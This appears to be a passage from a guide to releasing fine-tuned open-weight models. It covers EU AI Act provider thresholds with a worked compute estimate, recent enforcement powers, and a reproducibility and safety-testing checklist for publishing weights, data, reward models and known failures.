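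The same researchers say it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. They expect some models could enable serious misuse if their weights were public, and others could concentrate power if their owners kept them closed. The case for publishing looks strong for a small chat assistant built on a public base, but it is much weaker for a model that is clearly ahead of every public model in a dangerous skill.

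### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A team outside the EU can put a model on that market by uploading its weights to a public repository, even for free, if the upload is part of a commercial activity. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider.

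Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Some modifiers can neither find out nor estimate the original figure. They use a third of a fixed threshold instead:

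- about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model
- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk, a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations

**A worked case.** Suppose a team turns a base model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens, into an assistant. The Commission estimates training compute as 6 × weights × tokens, so the original training took

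6 × 1.7 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹² ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ operations

This is above 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. A third of this figure is 1.2 × 10²³.

The team fine-tunes the model on a million examples of 1,000 tokens each, in two passes, then runs RLHF on 250,000 answers of 400 tokens. That makes 2.1 billion training tokens:

6 × 1.7 × 10⁹ × 2.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

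Generating the answers and scoring them with an 8B reward model may not count toward the total, but including them would bring it to about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even then, the total is about one five-thousandth of what would make the team a provider. The compute used to train the reward model need not count. The team's training compute and the threshold are both proportional to the model's number of weights, so to reach the threshold the team would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens, a third of the number used to train the original model.

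Larger projects can come closer. The SFT checkpoint that Amazon kept for Rufus-Air took roughly 85,000 GPU-hours. If the hardware was H100s running at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, that is about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, more than four times the fixed threshold for ordinary models. It would exceed a third of the original compute only if the base model, with 12 billion active weights, had been trained on fewer than about 6 trillion tokens. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion, so a base model of this kind was probably trained on more than that minimum. A team planning a long run should record the base model's size and token count, because with those it can use the one-third threshold instead of the much stricter fixed one.

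A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification. The duties cover technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the new training data. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

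Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence removes the documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The copyright policy and data summary remain compulsory. The licence must not restrict use by number of users, so models built on Llama 3.1, whose licence sets a limit of 700 million, probably don't qualify for the exemption.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

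The one-third test appears to be unchanged. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A package of amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but according to the legal reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it did not roll back anything already in force. The test is only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

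Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model, but a provider of open weights could do little more than stop distributing them.

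The compute test may not last, since the Commission says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. One weakness of the test is that RLHF can greatly change a model's behaviour with a modest amount of compute. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study prepared for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine judging a modified model by its changed behaviour instead. Under such a rule, a small team could become a provider without coming near the compute threshold.

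A team that offers its assistant as a service has separate duties for the AI system built around the model. It must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Anyone who modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk, for example by adapting it to screen job applicants, may become that system's provider, as the think tank CERRE explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

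### A release checklist

| Item | What to publish | Use in reproducing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the final weights | Scores without outside filters, with the test prompts and scoring code | Shows whether a reproduction succeeded |
| Base model and licence | Exact checkpoint, tokenizer, chat template and every licence that applies | Essential |
| Training data | Example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts, after filtering | Essential |
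| Labeller guidelines | Instructions, languages, selection of labellers and agreement rates | Needed to collect comparable new labels |
| Reward model | Weights, input format and accuracy on the policy's own answers | Essential for repeating the RLHF stage exactly |
| Code and settings | Learning rates, KL coefficient, batch sizes, random seeds and software versions | Essential |
| Stage checkpoints | The model after SFT and after each later stage | Lets others repeat one stage without the earlier ones |
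| Known failures | Examples, how often they occur and where to report new ones | Not needed |

Before release, a team should test the exact files that people will download. Compressing the weights to save memory can change the model's answers, so a team that publishes a compressed version should test that too. The tests should run without any unpublished system prompt or service filter, because downloaders won't have them. The safety tests should include both harmful and harmless requests.

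The list of known failures should include the problems the team found in its own audit, such as longer answers, lost ability in some languages, or giving in when users object. Each release needs a version number so that users can tell whether a reported fault affects their copy.

Many teams can't publish everything, especially preference pairs bought from a supplier. The most useful things they can release instead are the SFT checkpoint, the reward model, the reinforcement learning prompts and the code. Others can then repeat the RLHF stage and try changes to it, although they can't check how the reward model learned its scores. If a team publishes only the final weights, people can use and test the assistant, but they can't tell which stage produced a given behaviour.

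Even with every item, a second run won't produce identical weights, and its scores may differ by a few points, as Tülu 3's repeated runs did. A team that has repeated its own run should publish the spread of scores so others know how closely they can expect to reproduce the results.
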